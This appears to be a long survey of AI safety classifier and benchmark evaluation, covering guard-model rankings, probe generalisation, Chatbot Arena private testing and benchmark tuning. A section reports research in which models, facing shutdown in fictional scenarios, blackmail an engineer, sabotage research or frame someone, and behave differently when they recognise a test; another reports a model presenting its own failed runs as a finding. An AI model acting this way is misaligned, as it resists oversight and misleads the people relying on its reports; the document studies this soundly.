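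Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy dropped little partly because it was already low. The model was wrong on half of the harmful prompts and a third of the harmless ones. Many of these errors were probably failures to classify the prompt rather than misjudgements about harm. Young reports that the model let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts, which suggests that it gave no readable verdict in most of the other failures. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

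With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Qwen3Guard's true accuracy on prompts of this kind could be from 26% to 42%, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's drop of 6.5 points could be chance. The 10 harmless prompts are far too few to measure false alarms, so a stricter guard model scores higher on the new prompts and loses almost no accuracy to false alarms.

### Contamination, a different source or harder prompts?

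Young suggests that contamination may explain the drop, meaning that the guard models' training data included the public test prompts. Young acknowledges that the study cannot confirm this, because the new prompts also differ from the public ones in ways other than being new.

They differ in style, and the models had trouble with style even on public data. Across all ten models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks. If the models had simply memorised public prompts, they should have done better on those collections too. (The error rates combine all the models, so they can't rule out contamination in Qwen3Guard alone.)

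Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's examples of prompts that a model should refuse include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a plea for a refund after the deadline. A guard model designed to detect dangerous content might reasonably allow both. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they could have been using a definition of harm that the guard models' developers did not share.

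A better test for contamination would use new prompts written by the same procedure as a public benchmark, as Recht and colleagues did with images for ImageNet. A drop of 57 points on those prompts would be hard to explain without contamination or overfitting. The same drop on prompts chosen for an unfamiliar style could come entirely from distribution shift and greater difficulty.

Young's results also show how much the choice of instruction template can affect accuracy on one corpus. Young tested five of the guard models with seven templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. ShieldGemma-2B placed third of the five with its best template and last with its worst.

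### What other probes learned from their training data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two sources, but they caught at most 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. In nine of 14 cases, they flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly than of the harmful ones in HarmBench, so a badly placed threshold cannot fully explain the poor results.

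To find out what the probes were detecting, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When a language model reworded the same harmless content, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. The probes had apparently learned how people phrase the requests in harmful datasets.

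More varied training data seems to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, these two-dataset probes caught at most 42% of AdvBench and wrongly flagged 6% to 14% of Dolly. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 91% of AdvBench and flagged 0.4% of Dolly. Part of the improvement in detection probably came from training on HarmBench, which is similar to AdvBench.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, whose harmless and harmful questions contain the same alarming words to prevent keyword shortcuts. Probes on four language models reached areas under the ROC curve of 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of XSTest question left out of training. On OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors, the areas fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the Llama probe dropped from second place to last. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts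 caught 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's.

Changing the language model mattered much less. Tsatsos applied the probes unaltered to newer models that developers had trained from the original four. On OR-Bench, the area changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

Whether a probe transfers can also depend on how closely the new source is related to the old ones. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple probe on 11 sources, some about safety and others about compliance with laws and regulations. The average area was 0.728 on sources left out of the probe's training and 0.849 when the probe was fitted to the source itself. The two scores were nearly the same on medical questions (0.917 against 0.916), but on legal questions the probe scored 0.549 when they were left out, close to guessing. It also did no better than guessing when all the safety sources or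 all the compliance sources were left out. A classifier that used only word frequencies also averaged 0.728 on left-out sources.

### Better transfer

Some probes do much better on new sources. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, left out one of 13 benchmarks at a time and found areas of around 0.95 for probes on Qwen3.5-9B. Probes on Llama and Gemma models scored lower, but following each prompt with an instruction to classify it raised their average area by 3.8 and 3.2 points. Naming the classes "A" and "B" in the instruction instead of "malicious" and "benign" made little difference.

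David and Fomin compared every benchmark's harmful prompts with the same pool of harmless ones. This makes results easier to compare across benchmarks, but it leaves out the harmless prompts specific to each source. The false alarms that Fomin's earlier probe produced on Enron came from prompts of that kind.

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini offers some evidence that the benefits of tuning can carry over to data from other sources. Kramár and colleagues trained the same probe design many times from different random starting points. Choosing among the resulting probes improved performance on both the validation prompts and the test prompts, which came from different distributions. They concluded that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data, though jailbreaks remained a problem.

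In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes only on artificial conversations written by GPT-4o. The probes had to recognise conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. To keep the probes from relying on individual words such as "trivial", the researchers removed training examples that a word-count classifier could identify from such words. Their best type of probe reached an average area under the ROC curve above 0.95 on the development portions of outside datasets, which include real medical records and conversations.

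GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets, and McKenzie and colleagues dropped the cases it found ambiguous, so the test was easier than real traffic would be. Even so, at a false-alarm rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new source to the training data improved the probes considerably.

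## How the ranking of safety classifiers changes with the benchmark

Published comparisons of guard models usually average scores over several public datasets and name a leader. That model may not be the best on every one of those datasets, or on a new one. Some comparisons report results for each dataset separately, so readers can check whether the top model changes from one to another.

### Fourteen guard models on four datasets

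Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 texts from four public datasets. Most of the texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, which contains naturally occurring writing, some of it offensive. BeaverTails contains questions to a chatbot and its answers, which people labelled by kind of harm. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are small sets of requests that a chatbot should refuse. Harsh and colleagues kept eight kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and threats, and ranked the models by recall.

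The table gives recall for eight of the models, with ranks among all 14 in brackets. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall. All the harmless texts come from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Guard model | RealToxicityPrompts (31,583 harmful) | BeaverTails (11,553) | StrongREJECT (154) | HarmBench (103) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 80.1% (1) | 94.8% (1) | 54.5% (11) | 100% (1=) | 46% |
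| Nemotron Safety Guard | 73.0% (2) | 88.3% (4) | 100% (1=) | 99.0% (3=) | 31% |
| EthicalEye | 71.5% (3) | 30.8% (13) | 23.4% (13) | 6.8% (13) | 36% |
| WildGuard | 66.6% (4) | 93.1% (3) | 100% (1=) | 100% (1=) | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 62.4% (5) | 85.6% (5) | 100% (1=) | 99.0% (3=) | 25% |
| MD-Judge | 62.2% (6) | 94.2% (2) | 100% (1=) | 99.0% (3=) | 31% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 22.0% (12) | 63.1% (10) | 92.9% (7) | 92.2% (8) | 11% |
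| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20.2% (13) | 36.3% (12) | 83.1% (9) | 80.6% (10) | 7% |

Qwen3Guard-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked first, with an overall recall of 84.0%. It missed 70 of the 154 StrongREJECT prompts, while five other models missed none. Harsh and colleagues suggest that a bias specific to the dataset is the cause. But Qwen3Guard caught all of the HarmBench requests, which are rather similar to StrongREJECT's, so a fault in the StrongREJECT run also seems possible.

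Those 70 prompts lower its overall recall by only 0.16 percentage points, because RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the harmful texts. If each dataset counted equally, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard would lead with an average of 90.1%, and Qwen3Guard would be sixth with 82.4%.

The correlation between the classifiers' rankings on two datasets ranges from 0.25, for RealToxicityPrompts and StrongREJECT, to 0.92, for BeaverTails and HarmBench. For the two large datasets, RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails, it is 0.65. Much of the disagreement comes from EthicalEye and two other small classifiers, which were built to detect toxic, hateful or impolite language. EthicalEye catches 92% of profanity but only 19% of violent content. Among the 11 guards based on language models, the correlation between the two large datasets is 0.94. Leaving out Qwen3Guard as well as the three small classifiers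 raises the lowest correlation from 0.25 to about 0.8, so similar guards mostly kept their order.

Ranking by recall favours models that flag many texts. A program that flagged every text would rank first. It would still rank seventh by F1, with a score of 0.71, because more than half of the texts are harmful. Nemotron ranks first by accuracy, and Qwen3Guard ranks fifth.

Qwen3Guard's rank also depends on how testers count its "controversial" label, which it can give instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe. Counting it as safe cuts recall from 84.0% to 46.8% and moves the model from first place to tenth, but also cuts the false-alarm rate from 46% to about 7%. PoliteGuard would then rank two places above Qwen3Guard, although it does little better than chance, flagging 59% of the harmful texts and 54% of the harmless ones.

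### Comparisons with more datasets and more fields

Bassani and Sanchez introduced GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets, in 2024 and first used it to compare 13 models. According to Harsh and colleagues, most of these were versions of Llama Guard and older moderation tools. GuardBench's public leaderboard gives each model a single F1 score across more than 30,000 English prompts from many sources, which can hide differences in how the models rank on each source. IBM Research reported in *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that its own Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places.

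Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, started from written policies instead of existing datasets. They extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and education. Language models with few safeguards wrote examples that break each rule, and a further prompt turned these into harmless examples on the same subject. (The benchmark also appeared under the name *PolyGuard*, which it shares with an unrelated guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen.)

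Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards and reported F1 separately for 12 areas within the eight fields. Versions of Granite Guardian came first in seven of the 12, which fits their success on GuardBench. A guard built on GPT-4o led in all three areas of social media, and MD-Judge 2 led on the EU's data protection law and on cybersecurity.

The rank correlation between messaging platforms and law is 0.91 for all 19 guards, but 0.09 for the six best guards on messaging platforms. Six guards are too few to show that the two rankings are unrelated, but TREC's spam filters showed a similar pattern, where much of the agreement between corpora came from the weak entries. The same six guards were also the top six in finance, human resources and education. A buyer could therefore use any one of these fields to identify the top six, but not to choose the best guard among them.

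*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a more stable order. It ranked five general-purpose language models as moderators, using about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Leaving out any one benchmark did not change the order. This is a weak test, because each new average still includes six of the seven benchmarks. The models' F1 scores were also far apart, ranging from 0.44 to 0.82, which made a change in order less likely.

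A 2026 comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, used 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The firm made it in partnership with Nvidia, which had four of its own guard models in the test. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, but a partner's interests could still affect the choice of datasets and summary measure, even if every test is run honestly.

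The summary measure here is F1 averaged over the three datasets with equal weight, so that the large ToxicChat set doesn't dominate. As a result, each of XSTest's 450 prompts counts roughly 11 times as much as each of ToxicChat's 5,083. Harsh and colleagues instead pooled all the texts, and Qwen3Guard's fall from first to sixth shows how much the weighting can affect a ranking.

### OpenAI's private test and two public ones

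OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy and a text, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. In a private test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. This rule lowers scores. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score about 46%.

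| Model | Private test, accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 120b guard beats gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, by 3.1 points on both the private test and the moderation set, but trails it by 1.7 points on ToxicChat. Only about 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts, roughly 360, are toxic, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

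If the reversal is real, the policies may explain it. On the first two tests, the models applied OpenAI's own policies to texts that OpenAI had labelled. On ToxicChat, outsiders had labelled the texts, and the models applied a short prompt adapted from OpenAI's policies. A guard specially trained to follow policies should have its greatest advantage when the policy matches the labels.

Harsh and colleagues gave the 20b version policies based on their own eight categories, and it ranked 13th out of 14. A benchmark result for this kind of guard measures the model and the policy text together.

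### Different definitions of harm

The datasets follow different policies. The table comes from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and gives F1 scores for classifying prompts. A star marks a result where the same developers made both the guard and the dataset.

| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
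| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4 | 82.1 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 54.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 88.9* |
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.6 | 81.0 | 81.4* | 86.8* | 81.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 85.6 |

OpenAI's moderation set has permissive labels, and Aegis has strict ones. For the seven older guards in the report, the rank correlation between the two datasets is −0.21. WildGuard ranks last of the seven on the moderation set and second on Aegis.

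Qwen3Guard's two modes differ only in how they count "controversial" texts. To teach the model that label, the Qwen Team split the training data in half. They trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier on each half by changing the proportion of safe examples, and ran both on the other half. They labeled a text "controversial" when the two classifiers disagreed on it.

On OpenAI's moderation set, Qwen3Guard-8B scores below all seven older guards in strict mode but would rank second in loose mode. On Aegis, it ranks first in strict mode and fourth in loose mode. The network produces the same outputs in both modes, so a guard's rank can change greatly even when what it can distinguish stays the same.

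The Qwen Team attribute such changes in ranking to inconsistent policies. The share of harmful prompts probably contributes too, because a more lenient classifier tends to get a higher F1 when harmful prompts are rare, as they are in ToxicChat.

The report's headline average of 90.0 for prompts uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. The Qwen Team disclose this, but it means using the test labels to choose the mode for each benchmark. With one fixed mode, the average is 86.2 or 86.3, depending on the mode, behind PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0. The choice hardly matters for classifying a chatbot's responses, where strict mode alone averages 83.6, the better mode on each benchmark averages 83.9, and the best older guard averages 79.9.

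In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the definition of harm from the choice of prompts. They studied 13 chat models instead of guards, using five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a language model with instructions for judging answers. They collected the chat models' answers once and ran every scorer on every answer.

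The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer labeled 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, labeled about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The safest and least safe models kept their places in the ranking under almost any combination of prompts and scorer, but one model adapted for finance moved nine places. The benchmarks' results agreed more closely for concrete harms such as fraud than for privacy or hate.

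### Doubtful labels

A label can also be wrong by the dataset's own definition. To check for this, Hu gave two recent language models the policies of six benchmarks and had them relabel 150 items. Their rate of agreement with the original labels implies that they labelled about 6% of the items differently. If such errors are random, they narrow the gaps between guards without changing their order. The order could change if the labels came from software similar to one of the classifiers being compared. TREC's organisers took this risk when they used some of the competing filters to find labelling mistakes.

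The labels in RealToxicityPrompts are based on scores from Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier. Harsh and colleagues called a text harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. More than half of the texts (37,513 of 67,521) have scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so a small change in the cut-off would relabel a large part of the benchmark.

Harsh and colleagues repeated their comparison with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7 and reported that the rankings were stable. The top three by recall stayed the same, but the leader by F1 changed from Qwen3Guard at 0.3 and 0.4 to Nemotron at 0.5, DynaGuard at 0.6 and Granite Guardian at 0.7. Part of this change is due to the share of texts counted as harmful, which falls from 91% to 24% as the cut-off rises.

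The scores also average the toxicity of a passage and of the text that follows it, but Harsh and colleagues say they evaluated only prompts. If the guards were not given the text that follows, some of their "errors" are due to words that were not in their input.

### Training data from the same source as the test

Many safety datasets have separate training and test portions. A developer who trains a guard on the training portion hasn't cheated, since the test prompts are different, but results on held-out datasets suggest that training on prompts from the same source can raise the guard's test score by many points.

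WildGuard's developers trained it on WildGuardTest's companion training set, and Nvidia's researchers trained NemoGuard on Aegis 2.0's. NemoGuard has the highest prompt score on Aegis 2.0, and WildGuard ties for first on WildGuardTest's prompts. However, on WildGuardTest's responses, WildGuard scores 75.4, behind NemoGuard (77.5), PolyGuard-Qwen (77.9) and Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode (78.9). NemoGuard also leads the older guards on ToxicChat. WildGuard's average lead over NemoGuard on prompts is just under three points with or without the three datasets that have starred results.

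Qwen3Guard's results are harder to mark. The Qwen Team describe 1.19 million training examples, partly labelled by people and partly generated by language models from "seed prompts", but do not name a public dataset as the source. OpenAI likewise does not list the examples it used to train gpt-oss-safeguard to classify text. A guard without a star in the table may therefore still have been trained on data from the same source as the benchmark.

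### Leaked test items and prompt formats

Leaked test prompts could also make guards rank differently on public and new prompts. Young suspected such a leak but could not prove it. The rank correlation between Young's two sets is only 0.10 for the nine guards with both scores listed, but this is weak evidence of leakage because the sets have very different shares of harmful prompts.

A guard can be more accurate with another guard's instruction template than with its own. Young found that Llama Guard 3 1B was most accurate with the template for ShieldGemma, Google's guard, at 62.4%, compared with 60.2% with its own. A tester who tries every template and reports the best result is tuning on the test set. Artificial Analysis avoided this by using the developers' documented format where one existed. For guards that need a policy, it wrote one policy for each mechanism and used it unchanged on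 all three datasets.

Wording also affects the language models that judge answers in safety tests, though perhaps less. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared six chat models under 12 versions of a judge's instructions. On average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order between one version and another, and these changes were concentrated in the middle of the ranking.

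### The case for public benchmarks

These weaknesses are visible because the benchmarks are public. Anyone can recalculate the Qwen Team's average with a single mode, or give Harsh and colleagues' four datasets equal weight. Hu released the test items and every model's decisions and confidence scores, so a critic can dispute individual labels. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's private test this way because OpenAI's report doesn't include the policies or the test items. Readers have to trust that the gap between 46.3% and 43.2% reflects a difference that matters to them.

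A large change in rank may also be useful information. Some operators want to block a borderline prompt before it reaches the chatbot, while others let it through and check the answer. The Qwen Team suggest that benchmarks differ for the same reason, and found that they were less consistent for prompts than for responses. Hu found that several guards missed more harmful content on benchmarks that covered kinds of harm the guards' developers had not documented. A buyer who needs a guard only for the documented kinds could reasonably ignore those results.

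This defence works only if the buyer can tell a difference of policy from a lack of ability, and a single F1 score can't distinguish the two. Testing a classifier at more than one threshold helps. On OpenAI's moderation set, switching Qwen3Guard-8B from strict to loose mode raises its F1 score from 68.8 to 81.3, so most of its apparent weakness there came from the strict threshold. ShieldGemma 9B scores 82.1 on the same set and 54.2 on WildGuardTest. Without its results at other thresholds, a buyer cannot know whether it is too lenient for WildGuardTest's labels or unable to recognise the harmful prompts.

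## Benchmark tuning in the comparison of AI models

SpamAssassin's developers could search for the values of a few hundred coefficients that misclassified the least mail. Nobody tunes a whole language model that way, because training sets billions of coefficients and a full run costs too much to repeat hundreds of times for one benchmark. But a developer usually has several finished versions, each slightly better at different tasks, and has to choose one to release. If the developer uses a benchmark to choose, the published score is the best of several, as it is for a spam filter with several settings.

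These versions can differ in quality far more than two neighbouring thresholds do, so more of the gain from choosing among them may be real, at least on that benchmark.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena was the most influential leaderboard for language models in early 2025. Visitors to its website type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators, LMArena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength θ:

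P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

score = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ

A lead of 50 points means odds of 10^(50/400), or 1.33 to 1, which is about 57% of the votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies were testing many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 of the site's two-model contests. In most of them, they asked the models to identify themselves. (A vote doesn't count once a model has revealed its identity.) The answers revealed 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. Meta tested its models in the month before it released Llama 4. A company could look at all its private scores, release one model and leave the other scores unpublished.

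Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they simulated the effect. The best of 20 model versions scored about 50 points above the average of 1,200. The original paper put the gain at about 100 points, and a summary box in the revised paper still gives that figure, for 10 model versions. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer published the best of several versions, while the stronger family's developer submitted only one.

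### How much of the gain is luck?

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. The two sides disagree more about what to call the gain than about the arithmetic.

After n votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. If a company submitted 50 identical versions, the highest score would exceed their true score by an average of 2.25 × 6.3, or 14 points, according to the best-of-k formula. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case because they use the upper bound √(2 ln k) instead of the average. If Meta's 27 versions were all equally good, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average.

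The larger gains in the simulations come from real differences between versions. Suppose the true scores of 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example that Singh and colleagues also use. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21, and the highest is on average 47 points above the mean. About 43 of those points are real and 4 are luck. Luck contributes less than it did among identical versions because it now has less effect on which version comes first.

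Singh and colleagues count all of this as bias. LMArena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the original simulation mixed up chance with real differences, and that helping to select the best model "is part of a benchmark's job". LMArena is right about the 43 points as far as its own voters are concerned, because they would go on preferring that version in new votes.

The comparison between companies can still mislead. Suppose company A's versions average 1,200 points and company B's average 1,220, with the same spread as before. A tests 20 versions and publishes the best, while B submits one at random. A's model would score about 1,239 on average, with only about 4 of those points due to luck, and B's would average 1,220. A's higher rank would usually reflect a real preference among visitors for its published model. But a reader who concluded that A builds better models would be wrong,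 because B could have gained as much by testing 20 versions.

The size of the gain depends on how much versions differ, and LMArena complained that Singh and colleagues had chosen that number arbitrarily. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions needs a standard deviation of about 27. The only direct evidence comes from two small tests that Singh and colleagues ran on the real leaderboard:

| Models submitted | Scores | Models ranked between them |
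|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,069 and 1,052 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,097 and 1,059 | 9 |

The published intervals imply that the identical copies were about 1.1 standard errors apart, which is ordinary noise, as LMArena pointed out. But four other models ranked between them, and a company that published only the higher score would have benefited from the noise. The two versions of the larger model were about 2.2 standard errors apart, so some of that difference is probably real. A single pair gives little information about the spread among Meta's 27.

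LMArena also disputed the charge of favouritism. Its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena's systems could handle. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. For developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. If the score pools old and new votes, a model with 2,000 of each would still keep half of what it first gained by luck.

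In an earlier statement, LMArena had stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company could still use dozens of hidden scores to choose which model to release. If every private score were published, as Singh and colleagues recommend, readers would at least know the k in best-of-k, the number of models from which the company chose the best.

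### Training on the leaderboard's prompts

Private testing also gives a company data, because developers who run their models on their own servers can keep every prompt that Arena visitors send. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of training on such prompts. They trained three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

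| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but accuracy on the exam-style MMLU did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. MMLU is a poor test of that conclusion, since it mostly measures knowledge and gives no credit for a well-written answer. Testing the copies on prompts from another chatbot's users would have shown whether they had learned to please people in general or only Arena's visitors. LMArena objected that the experiment doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has no human voters.

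### Training Claude on cases like the test

Anthropic's safety researchers ran an experiment much closer to tuning a filter on one corpus. In 2025 the company had reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it could blackmail him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model took the unethical option in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

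The obvious approach was to train on similar cases. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers trained the model only on answers in which the AI refused the unethical option. In a second attempt, they instructed the model writing the answers to think about ethics and transparency, then removed this instruction before training. These answers explained the refusal more fully.

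In the alternative, the user faced the dilemma. They asked for advice about a situation where breaking a rule or evading oversight would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave a careful answer. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Unethical option taken |
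|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with reasoned refusals | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Cases like the test, with reasoned refusals | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging benchmarks. The two models did equally well on this test, so a developer who had only its results could not have told which one to release. On a broader automated audit of Claude's behaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall result, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour.

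This failure is due to distribution shift, not adaptive overfitting. The model would probably have done well on more scenarios of the same kind, but its improvement did not extend to different kinds.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles works better than demonstrating good behaviour, but their comparison can't fully separate the effect of teaching principles from the effect of how they produced the answers. Only the advice data went through the final rewrite. When trained on advice data without that rewrite, the model took the unethical option 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training, so changing the subject from test-like cases to advice was not enough. It would be interesting to see the audit results for test-like cases whose answers had gone through the same rewrite.

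The researchers tried many datasets and compared them on the three scenarios, so the advice data's score of about 1% is the result of tuning too. But luck can't explain a fall from 22%, and the audit gives separate evidence.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an early-stage model on generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of which showed a user talking to an assistant. They then trained it on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These rates come from one scenario and a different training procedure, so they aren't comparable with the 22% in the table. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The advantage persisted when the researchers gave models of this kind further safety training by reinforcement learning.

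Anthropic's released models support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on cases like the test. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues found one result that resembles a dataset shortcut. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name, so some of its safety training seems to have been tied to that name. A separate problem is that a model that recognises a test may behave differently there than in ordinary use, even if nobody tuned it on similar cases.

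### Leading models on Epoch's own work

Even without being tuned to a benchmark, a model can do worse on real work than its scores suggest. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

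The October round of the same project had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, the earlier versions Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met an average of 65% of the requirements on Epoch's checklist. It stresses that such work still fails the task, since Epoch would reject or revise it.

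With so few tasks, the tie is imprecise. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, the average gap has a standard error of 7.5 points, so two models that tie could really differ by as much as 15 points on this kind of work.

Models with similar index scores can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, while GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics. If Epoch's work needs more of what one model does well, that model should do better there even if neither developer tuned its model to benchmarks.

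The benchmarks and the office tasks also test different skills. Most benchmarks use problems that are easy to grade, and the models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needs judgement. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment and set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A model would rarely have the chance to make this mistake on a benchmark that checks only final answers.

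Hong and colleagues include training to the benchmark among the reasons why scores overstate usefulness. But their results can't show how much it contributes, because that would require comparing each model with a version whose developers had ignored the benchmarks in training and selection.

The choice of tasks also matters. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This makes sense for finding out what people still need to do, but it leaves out one of Fable's successes and makes the average harder to interpret as a general score. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. If GPT-6.2 Astra owed its strength mainly to tuning on older benchmarks, it should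 have fallen behind on this new one.

### Fresh questions

The most direct check for tuning is to rebuild a test with new material, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Epoch did something similar with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game almost ten years old, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. Models have been trained on a great deal of text about the original. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra, playing at the hardest setting, won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel.

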